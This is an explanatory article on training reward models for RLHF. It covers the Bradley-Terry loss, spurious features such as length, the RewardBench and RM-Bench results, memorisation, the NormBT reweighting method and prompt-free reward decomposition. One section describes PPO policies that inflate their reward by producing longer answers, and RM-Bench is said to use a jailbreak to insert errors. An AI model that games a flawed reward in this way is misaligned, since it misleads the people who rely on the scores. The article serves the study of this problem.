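# Training reward models on the generalisable part of preference data

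## Preference pairs, reward models and spurious features

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers so that it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer, then use the scores to train a language model. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is used to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

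A comparison shows only which answer the annotator preferred, not why. If annotators picked the longer answer somewhat more often, a reward model can lower its training loss by giving longer answers higher scores, and it will keep doing so on prompts where length doesn't make an answer better.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which annotators pick one of the answers and sometimes grade how much better it is. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three open datasets that get their labels in different ways. In WebGPT, people judged long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes on StackExchange decide the winner. In RLCD, a language model writes both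 answers, and the one it was prompted to make bad counts as rejected. Human annotators disagree with each other, so *RewardBench* puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older test sets at 60 to 70%.

To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a linear layer that outputs one number. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the score as

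$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h(x,y)$ the vector with which the language model represents the two together, and $w$ and $b$ the parameters of the new layer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for everything trainable, including the language model underneath. Only differences between scores matter, since $b$ cancels in any comparison. The difference that training works on is the reward gap: the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one.

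*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. When the wrong sentence also had an extra seven-word clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, it got 4.66. The correct sentence therefore scored only 0.01 above the short wrong one, and 0.18 below the longer wrong one.

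Developers use such scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as the reward for further training of the language model, which is then called the policy. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which compares the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the policy $\pi$ with its probability under a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

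### What one pair teaches

The standard training loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns a reward gap $\Delta$ into the probability that the chosen answer wins, $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

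$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, and for a single pair that step points along

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \Delta .$$

The factor in front measures how wrong the model still is. At a gap of 0 it equals 0.5. At a gap of 3 it equals 0.047, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently contributes a gradient about a tenth as large as an undecided pair does, other things equal. At a gap of −3, where the model is confidently wrong, it equals 0.953. Full-gradient training is the ordinary procedure in which every sampled preference pair contributes this whole gradient.

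The expression contains no information about why the chosen answer won. The factor depends only on the gap, and $\nabla_\theta \Delta$ points toward whatever would widen the gap, whether or not it made the answer better. Suppose a toy reward model has two inputs, correctness and length, and both weights start at zero. In a training pair, the chosen answer leads by 1 on correctness and by 2 on length. The gap is 0, so the factor is 0.5, and a step with learning rate 1 sets the weights to 0.5 and 1. In a new pair where the correct answer is the shorter one, with differences of 1 and −2, the gap is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the model scores the wrong answer higher. The update would have been the same even if the annotator of the training pair had cared only about correctness.

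Xie and colleagues measured something similar in real reward models. Among pairs with nearly equal gaps, the gradients were larger when the two answers were farther apart in the model's representation. On pairs from reasoning tasks, where a single bug may be all that separates good code from bad, the average gradient was smaller than in any other category they looked at. The size of an update therefore also reflects the distance between the two answers' representations, which has no fixed relation to how much better one answer is.

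### Spurious features, with length as the example

A spurious feature is a property of answers that predicts the preference label in the training data but does not make an answer better. The generalisable part of the preference signal is the part that still predicts preferences when prompts, writers or surface style change. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction by dividing the features of a prompt and answer into a core block $\phi_c$ and a spurious block $\phi_s$, and assuming that the preference depends only on $\phi_c$. The spurious block can still correlate with the label in training, but the correlation may not persist once the model is in use. According to the paper's theory, adding more pairs from the same source does not stop a reward model from relying on spurious features, because that reliance comes from the training distribution.

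Real data do not come with such a division, so most of this literature studies features that are easy to count, most often length. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer is the chosen one in 56 to 63% of pairs. They trained a reward model on each dataset, had a language model write eight answers to each prompt, and computed the correlation between length and score within each set of eight.

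| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer is the chosen one | Correlation of length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Synthetic | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The preference labels favour longer answers only mildly, but the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. WebGPT's labels have the weakest tilt toward long answers, yet the reward model trained on them had the scores most correlated with length. That model ranked 61.5% of held-out WebGPT pairs correctly, about six percentage points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

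Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be a legitimate thing to reward, since a longer answer can contain more information. Some of the 56 to 63% surely reflects that. The case against rewarding length rests on examples where the longer answer isn't better, such as the padded sentence about the cat. Test data must include such examples to show how a reward model handles them.

### Three kinds of out-of-distribution test

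An out-of-distribution input is a prompt or answer that differs from the training data in source, style or writer. These are three different tests, and a reward model can pass one and fail another.

A reward model can do well in training while making little use of the prompt, and it may then fail on new prompts. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different training examples typically contain different answers, so the loss falls as long as the reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers grow, even if the model ignores the prompts. Such a model has no good basis for judging an answer that suits one question and not another.

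A style test changes an answer's presentation, for example by shortening it or removing its headings and bullet points, while keeping the question, the facts and any errors the same. If the ranking flips, the reward model was relying on presentation. This is the most direct check for reliance on a known spurious feature, but it only covers the features that the test's designers thought to vary.

The hardest test uses answers from a policy optimised against the reward model. Optimisation favours high-scoring answers, including those scored too high, so it tends to expose the reward model's mistakes. Singhal and colleagues saw this happen with PPO on WebGPT, where the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained; the rest came from the shift to longer answers.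 They then trained a policy on a reward that depended on length alone. Simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may have a length bias of their own. A fixed test set cannot contain answers from the optimised policy, because they do not exist until someone runs the optimisation, so a corrected reward model may pass a benchmark and still fail under optimisation.

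### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Most of the evidence on debiasing methods comes from a few public benchmarks, and they differ in which of these tests they perform.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer that people have verified. The prompts are divided into Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). A reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gets 50%. (The original leaderboard also averaged in older preference test sets, at half weight.) Many of the Chat pairs set a strong language model against a much weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. Liu and colleagues object to such pairs because a reward model could get them right by recognising the style of powerful models. Chat Hard is less open to this objection because it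 includes rejected answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different prompt. Scores drop sharply there: Starling-RM-34B got 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlate with worse downstream results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the benchmark around new prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and the team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The final score is the unweighted average over six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Ties questions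 have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the margin between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. RewardBench 2 scores correlate closely with best-of-N results but less closely with PPO results. Malik and colleagues found that PPO performance can drop badly when the reward model and policy are built from different base models, regardless of the benchmark score. RewardBench 2 is a good test of how reward models handle new prompts, but it does not systematically vary the style of its answers, so a drop in the average score cannot be attributed to style.

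### RM-Bench and its three splits

RM-Bench tests reward models for style bias. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the chosen and the rejected answer, so that the writer's identity would not distinguish them. The exception is harmful answers to dangerous prompts, which came from an uncensored Llama model. For chat, they used a jailbreak to insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked that the errors were there. For code and mathematics, they sampled repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect answer, using unit tests to check code and known solutions to check mathematics. The benchmark has 529 mathematics prompts, 441 safety prompts, 228 code prompts, and a chat set whose size is given as 129 in one place in the paper and 183 in another.

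Each answer then comes in three styles. GPT-4o's default is detailed with Markdown formatting. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the formatting to get a detailed plain-text version, and summarise that to get a concise one. In the chat domain the chosen answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens respectively. Three versions of the chosen answer against three of the rejected one make nine comparisons per prompt:

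| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the richer style. In Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. Every comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, so correctness should decide all nine. RM-Bench never compares two correct answers, where a reader might reasonably prefer the more detailed one.

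The three accuracies are easier to interpret together if we model the reward gap as $c + s\,k$, where $c$ is the part due to content, $k$ is how many steps richer the chosen answer's style is, and $s$ is the weight on style. $k$ is 1 or 2 on Easy, 0 on Normal, and −1 or −2 on Hard. When $s = 0$, the three accuracies are the same. When $s$ is above zero, style corrects some wrong content judgements on Easy and reverses some right ones on Hard. Lowering $s$ weakens both effects, so accuracy falls on Easy, rises on Hard and stays about the same on Normal. The accuracy lost on Easy comes from pairs that the reward model had been getting right only because of style. A reward model that got better at judging content would instead tend to improve on all three.

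Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on average in the original RM-Bench paper, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is worse than guessing. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 had scored 99.4% on the Chat section of RewardBench, but got 43.3% on RM-Bench Hard across all domains. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gives an example of a successful correction. Reweighting the training pairs of a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised its Hard score from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and Normal barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%.

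A higher Hard score is an improvement only until it matches the Easy score. The DPO-trained model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. Its Hard score is the highest among the paper's top twenty models, but by the reasoning above, the fact that it exceeds the Easy score indicates a style bias towards short, plain answers.

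## Why ordinary training learns features that do not carry over

Consider a reward model whose only input is which of the two answers is longer. It has a single weight $\theta$. The reward gap is $\theta$ if the chosen answer is the longer one and $-\theta$ if it is the shorter one. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the training pairs, which is about the rate in the Stack dataset. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then

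$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(\theta) - 0.4\,\log\sigma(-\theta),$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(\theta) = 0.6$, which gives $\theta = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With 100 pairs the fitted weight has a standard error of about 0.2, and with 10,000 pairs about 0.02. Extra pairs pin the weight down near 0.41, and no number of them brings it to zero.

The longer answer's 60% win rate in training could come from annotators who like long answers, or from long answers being correct more often. The model can't separate these causes because it has no input for correctness. On new pairs where the longer answer wins only 40% of the time, the model ranks 40% of them correctly and its average loss is 0.75. A model that ignored length would have a loss of 0.69.

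### Mean spurious bias and leakage

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) develop a general theory of this effect in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study DPO with log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. When $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy's weights are all zero, the DPO loss for such a policy equals the Bradley-Terry loss for a linear reward model $r_\theta = \theta^\top \phi$, so the results also apply to these reward models.

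The features again split into a core block and a spurious block. Write $\delta$ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Invariance: if someone changes an answer's spurious features and holds its core features fixed, human preferences stay the same. True utility therefore gives spurious features zero weight.
- Local regime: reward gaps are small, $|\theta^\top\delta| \ll 1$ with high probability. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ in the gradient is then close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\Delta}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 for gaps up to 1.
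- The matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$ is positive definite, so no feature difference is always a fixed combination of the others.

With $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\delta]$ for the average difference, the average gradient is approximately $-\tfrac12\mu + \tfrac14\Sigma\theta$. It vanishes where $\Sigma\theta = 2\mu$. For one core and one spurious feature, solving for the spurious weight gives

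$$\theta_s = \frac{2\,(a\,\mu_s - k\,\mu_c)}{ab - k^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average squared differences in the core and the spurious feature, and $k$ is the average product of the two differences.

The term $a\mu_s$ is mean spurious bias. Chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average, so the feature predicts the winner. This is the only term in the length-only model, where the approximation gives 0.40 and the exact value is 0.41. The term $k\mu_c$ is leakage, which arises when the spurious feature correlates with a feature that matters. Leakage has a minus sign, so if longer answers tend to be more correct but chosen answers are not longer than rejected ones on average, the fitted model penalises length.

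Moya and colleagues prove that if either $\mu_s$ or the correlation is nonzero, the optimum puts nonzero weight on the spurious features, except in a measure-zero set of problem instances where the two terms cancel exactly.

Neither $\mu$ nor $\Sigma$ depends on the number of pairs, which is why more data from the same source doesn't help. The paper splits a model's excess loss on deployment data, compared with the best weights for those data, into two parts. The estimation part comes from having finitely many pairs and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small term due to regularisation. The shift part would remain even with infinitely many pairs. In the length example, the shift part is 0.08, the difference between the loss of 0.75 and the 0.67 that the best weight for the new data would achieve.

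This bound also assumes that feature differences have length at most 1, that the weights have length at most some fixed $B$, and that reward gaps are small in both training and deployment. The second moments of the deployment data must also stay within a constant multiple of the training loss's curvature in every direction, which rules out deployment data that vary along directions the training data barely covered. A weight on a spurious feature does no harm as long as the feature predicts the winner as it did in training. When the averages of the core features stay fixed, the objective changes by approximately $\tfrac12\theta_s^\top(\mu_s^{\text{deploy}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}})$.

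### When the optimum ignores a spurious feature

The exceptional set in the theorem is important even though it has measure zero. Suppose the annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model with weights $\theta^\dagger$ that are zero on every spurious feature, and the reward model has all the core features as inputs. Training is then logistic regression with the right inputs and functional form. For each pair, the expected loss is lowest when the model's win probability equals the annotators', and $\theta^\dagger$ achieves this for all pairs at once. The population optimum therefore gives a spurious feature zero weight, however strongly it correlates with the core features.

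The formula above gives the same result. In the small-gap approximation, such annotators produce $\mu = \tfrac12\Sigma\theta^\dagger$, and substituting this makes $a\mu_s$ equal to $k\mu_c$. Mean spurious bias and leakage are both present, but they cancel. These annotators guarantee the cancellation, which would be an unlikely coincidence if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were arbitrary.

The table shows example cases where correctness is the core feature and length is the spurious one, with $a = b = 1$ and $k = 0.5$.

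| What annotators reward | Model's inputs | $\mu_c$ | $\mu_s$ | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Both | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness | Length only | 0.20 | 0.10 | n/a | 0.20 |
| Correctness and length | Both | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Correctness and brevity | Both | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

Invariance alone does not guarantee a zero weight. The model must also be correctly specified, meaning that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model in features that the reward model has. Moya and colleagues don't make this assumption, and they point out that their theory doesn't require a Bradley-Terry annotator. When correctness is missing from the model's inputs, invariance still holds, but length gets a weight of 0.20. A linear model can also go wrong with all the right inputs if utility isn't linear in them. If annotators reward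 length, invariance does not hold for the labels, and a model that weights length is fitting them correctly.

Some preference data can't distinguish core features from spurious ones. In one of the paper's examples, a core feature and a spurious feature always change together, so $\Sigma$ is not positive definite. Gradient descent starting from zero gives each feature half the weight, and adding more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change the split.

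The paper's experiments include both correctly specified and misspecified cases. In one set of linear simulations, the simulated annotators also put weight on the spurious block, so the fitted weights reproduce theirs. A more informative run uses labels that depend only on the core block, with the spurious block correlated with it. Over 15,000 training steps, the spurious weights overshot the predicted size, then drifted down but finished above it. Moya and colleagues attribute this to reward gaps growing beyond the local regime. The spurious weights could also have been returning to zero. Near the start, the gradient step points along $\mu$, which raises the spurious weights, and later steps undo this as the core weights grow. If so, stopping early can leave a reward model with spurious weights that would be zero at its optimum.

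One simulation is hard to reconcile with the cancellation. Its labels also come from the core block alone, yet with up to 50,000 training pairs, accuracy levelled off just below chance once the spurious features changed sign. The listed settings include a limit of 1 on the length of the weight vector. If the fit enforced that limit and the annotators' weight vector was longer, the model could not have matched it and would have relied on correlated features instead.

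In the neural-network experiment, the labels depend on a hidden quality variable that the network never receives. The core features contain copies of it with noise of size 1.0, while a shortcut feature tracks it with noise of only 0.15. Relying on the shortcut fits such data well, and the network learned to do so under ordinary training. When the shortcut's correlation with quality was reversed, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed low as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

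The test closest to practice used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with DPO on 5,000 written comparisons of hotels. Utility depended on attributes such as price, distance and star rating. Building age, lobby size and staff numbers had no effect on utility but tracked it almost perfectly in training. Accuracy was 92% on data similar to the training set, 74% when these spurious attributes no longer tracked utility, and 64% when their correlation with utility was reversed. The text contained all the relevant facts, so in one sense the model had every core feature. But it had to combine several facts to work out utility, while any one spurious attribute was almost enough to predict it. Real reward models are in a similar position because an answer's length is easier to represent than the soundness of its argument.

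### What reward models memorise

Human preference data don't come with a list of core and spurious features, and whether anyone can write one is a separate problem. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) approached the question indirectly by looking for pairs that a reward model ranks correctly only if it has trained on them.

The experiments used two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. Each time, these participants picked the best of four answers, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

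For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on data from different subsets of users. Every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability the model gives to the human choice in those 20 runs, minus the average in the other five. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.35, the score is 0.60. High scores were rare, because the models ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them.

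To find out what kinds of pairs get memorised, the team labelled each answer with 84 features, such as complexity, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' own metadata. A small network then predicted each score from the differences between the two answers. It explained 39% of the variance in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. For performance on held-out pairs, it explained 52% and 38%.

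On PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written the answers. The reward model isn't told which one wrote an answer, but it can pick up on style, and it scored some language models' answers higher than others', broadly in line with people's preferences. This looks like mean spurious bias in real data, since the identity of the language model predicts the winner. When an answer from a favoured language model lost, the reward model did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on pairs it had trained on. So it seems to have memorised the exceptions during training while keeping its preference for certain language models.

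In Community Alignment, which has only one writer, the artefact concerned the users. The reward models did markedly worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, so the team concludes that the models memorised a trait of that wave. This evidence is weaker than the result on writers because education and recruitment wave almost coincide in these data, and a real difference in taste between the groups would produce much the same result.

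Length and compliance behaved differently from these artefacts, because the reward models applied them too widely. The models tended to get a pair right without having seen it when the chosen answer was the longer or more complex one, but had to memorise the pair when it was the simpler one. They also generalised to chosen answers that complied with a request but had to memorise those that refused. The chosen answers in the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs were typically brief, sometimes a single word. On unfamiliar pairs, the models therefore default to the longer and more compliant answer, even though they have fitted many counterexamples in training. Flattery mattered little overall, except that the models did worse on held-out pairs when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question.

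A reward model can be highly accurate on its training pairs and still have a length bias. Testing on held-out pairs from the same writers and users can also miss such artefacts. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend test sets that hold out whole groups of users or all responses from particular models.

They also argue that reward models memorise the wrong pairs. An ideal reward model would get the obvious cases right by general rules and memorise the close calls. Instead, the more strongly people preferred one answer, the better the models did on the pairs they were trained on, while performance on held-out pairs barely changed except at the extremes. Part of this pattern is built in on PRISM, because the training loss used people's ratings to set the size of the preference. On Community Alignment, they inferred the strength of preference from other users' choices and didn't give it to the reward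 model, and they found a similar pattern.

All of these results are associations, and the scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The team also trained for three epochs even though validation results were best after one, so the models probably memorised more than a typical reward model would. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions.

### Distant pairs get larger updates

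Easy pairs take up a surprising amount of training, given that the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is small for any pair the model ranks confidently. But Xie and colleagues explain why gradients also tend to grow with the distance between the two answers' representations.

The score is $w^\top h + b$, so the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the final layer's weights $w$ is just the difference between the two representations. The size of the update to that layer is exactly

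$$\|\nabla_w\,\ell\| = \big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big\|h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\big\|.$$

If the model misranks two answers at distance 2, with a gap of −1, the update to the final layer has size 0.73 × 2 = 1.5. If it correctly ranks two answers at distance 10, with a gap of 1, the update has size 0.27 × 10 = 2.7, which is almost twice as large even though the ranking needs no correction.

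For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound. If the network's derivatives at two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between their representations, the whole gradient is at most

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\sqrt{1 + (L\|w\|)^2}\;\big\|h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\big\|.$$

An upper bound doesn't show that distant pairs must have large gradients. The evidence for that is their measurements on pairs with similar gaps.

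If the representations were fixed and the model correctly specified, this weighting would do no harm in the long run. The distance between two answers doesn't depend on which one won, so it changes how much each pair counts without moving the optimum. But a real reward model can't fit every pair and its training stops early, so it matters which pairs count most. Answers that differ in tone, length and format probably tend to be far apart, whereas a correct program and a copy with one bug are close together.

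The proposed fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{m_t}{\|h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\| + \epsilon},$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of the distance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats the multiplier as a constant and computes no gradient through it. With an average distance of 5, the misranked pair above now gets an update of 3.7 and the correctly ranked one 1.3. The extra cost is negligible, because the model computes the representations anyway.

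Xie and colleagues trained two base models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with NormBT.

| Base model | Training data | Average | Reasoning | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 72.3 → 73.6 | 75.4 → 80.7 | 40.4 → 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 75.2 → 77.0 | 71.7 → 76.9 | 49.9 → 49.8 |
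| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 78.6 → 80.1 | 77.5 → 80.7 | 73.4 → 73.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Skywork | 80.3 → 81.5 | 67.1 → 74.6 | 78.3 → 78.7 |

The gains are mostly in Reasoning, as expected from the analysis. Some scores fell elsewhere. For example, the Llama model trained on Skywork dropped from 86.0% to 83.8% on Chat. Chat Hard scores barely changed. For the Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback, plain gradient clipping, which caps the size of the overall update, raised Reasoning to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. The running average is essential. Without it, the same model's average score dropped to 67.8%, well below its score with ordinary training.

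NormBT also relies on close pairs being informative. Xie and colleagues argue that they often are in well-curated data, because a small difference decides which answer is right. In noisier data, the annotator may have had little basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers, and NormBT would amplify those labels as well.

In best-of-N sampling with up to about 400 answers per prompt, NormBT picked answers that a larger "gold" reward model scored higher. The gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, and the smaller model's training pairs came from the same dataset, so this test could miss a bias common to all of it.

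RM-Bench is a better test of whether NormBT reduces reliance on style. For one pair of models, NormBT lowered accuracy on Easy comparisons from 84.6% to 83.8%, but raised it from 59.5% to 60.7% on Normal ones and from 29.5% to 32.5% on Hard ones. The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 55 points to 51, but the NormBT model still preferred the wrong answer about two times in three when that answer had the richer style.

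## Updating only on pairs whose preference depends on the prompt

NormBT weights a pair by the distance between its answers, regardless of why the model ranks one above the other. Mao and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on the prompt at all, using QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, and two of its training datasets. For each preference pair, they computed the reward gap between the two answers with the original prompt, then with other prompts from the same dataset. The gaps under the wrong prompts still centred on the original values.

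Suppose a reward model scores a good answer about boiling an egg 2 points above a poor one, and keeps about the same gap when the prompt is replaced with a question about tax law, for which both answers are useless. This model will rank answers wrongly when the better one depends on the request, for example when one user wants a one-line definition and another wants a lecture.

A wrong prompt can greatly change the score of a single answer even if it doesn't change the gap between two answers. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B separates matched from randomly mismatched prompts by a margin of 3.16 on a standard validation set. If both answers in a pair lose about 3 points when the prompt changes, the gap between them stays about the same. The margin fell to 0.51 without the marker that ends the chat template, so the results of prompt swaps can depend heavily on formatting.

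### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues write the score as a sum of two parts,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y),$$

where $r_1$ is the prompt-related reward and $r_2$ the prompt-free reward. The reward gap splits in the same way, $\Delta = \Delta r_1 + \Delta r_2$. In the plainer words of their conference poster, Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown, and the prompt-related gap as the extra preference information that the prompt supplies.

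The sum doesn't determine $r_1$ and $r_2$, since you can add any function of the answer to $r_2$ and subtract it from $r_1$ without changing the sum. The paper uses mutual information to choose a split. Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as $\mathrm{MI}(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$, where $H$ is Shannon entropy, and it is zero when the variables are independent.

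The variables here are four random preference labels, each equal to 1 if the first answer wins:

- $W$ comes from the whole reward and equals 1 with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$.
- $\tilde W$ also comes from the whole reward, but its probability is the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the prompts that could have led to these two answers.
- $Z$ comes from the prompt-related part, with probability $\sigma(\Delta r_1)$.
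- $\tilde Z$ comes from the prompt-free part, with probability $\sigma(\Delta r_2)$.

The split must satisfy

$$\mathrm{MI}(Z;\tilde W) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(\tilde Z;\tilde W) = \mathrm{MI}(\tilde Z; W).$$

The condition on $Z$ keeps prompt-free preferences out of the prompt-related part. The condition on $\tilde Z$ keeps information about the prompt out of the prompt-free part. Mao and colleagues prove that this second condition holds automatically when $r_2$ depends only on the answer.

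A useless split also meets both conditions. If $\Delta r_1$ is $+\infty$ and $\Delta r_2$ is $-\infty$ for every pair, then $Z$ is always 1 and $\tilde Z$ is always 0. Because both are constant, every mutual information involving them is zero. The paper excludes this case by choosing the split with the largest entropy $H(Z)$ among those that meet the conditions. This entropy is zero when $Z$ is constant and reaches its maximum of one bit when $Z$ equals 1 half the time.

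Mao and colleagues prove that a split attains this maximum if, for every pair of answers,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac12 ,$$

where the average runs over prompts weighted by $P(x \mid y_1, y_2)$. Averaged over the prompts that might have produced the two answers, the prompt-related part then favours neither. The proof doesn't show that this is the only optimum. The entropy objective and the mutual-information conditions concern averages over the whole dataset, so with three or more answer pairs, deviations from one half can offset each other. The pair-by-pair version has the advantage that it is easy to compute.

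### Finding the prompt-free gap

The left side of the equation falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution. For example, a pair might have reward gaps of 4, 1 and 1 under three equally likely prompts. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the prompt-free gap must lie between −10 and 10.

| Value tried for $\Delta r_2$ | Average of $\sigma(\Delta - \Delta r_2)$ | Remaining interval |
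|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.815 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 0.102 | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.394 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.605 | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 | 0.494 | 1.25 to 1.875 |

The search converges to about 1.84. If the gap under the pair's own prompt was 4, then 2.16 of it is prompt-related. The prompt-related gap under each of the other two prompts is −0.84.

The plain mean of the three gaps is 2, which is close, but the mean can be far off. In an example from the paper, one answer scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first answer leads by 999 on average but loses on 99.9% of prompts. The equation above gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, which matches the preference on most prompts, because the logistic function limits the influence of any one prompt.

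The weights $P(x \mid y_1,y_2)$ are harder to compute. By Bayes' rule they are proportional to $P(x)\,P(y_1,y_2 \mid x)$, so the procedure samples prompts from the dataset and weights each by the probability of the two answers given that prompt. If a language model with accessible parameters generated the answers, this probability is a product of token probabilities. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight of $p$ and each of $K-1$ other prompts a weight of $(1-p)/(K-1)$.

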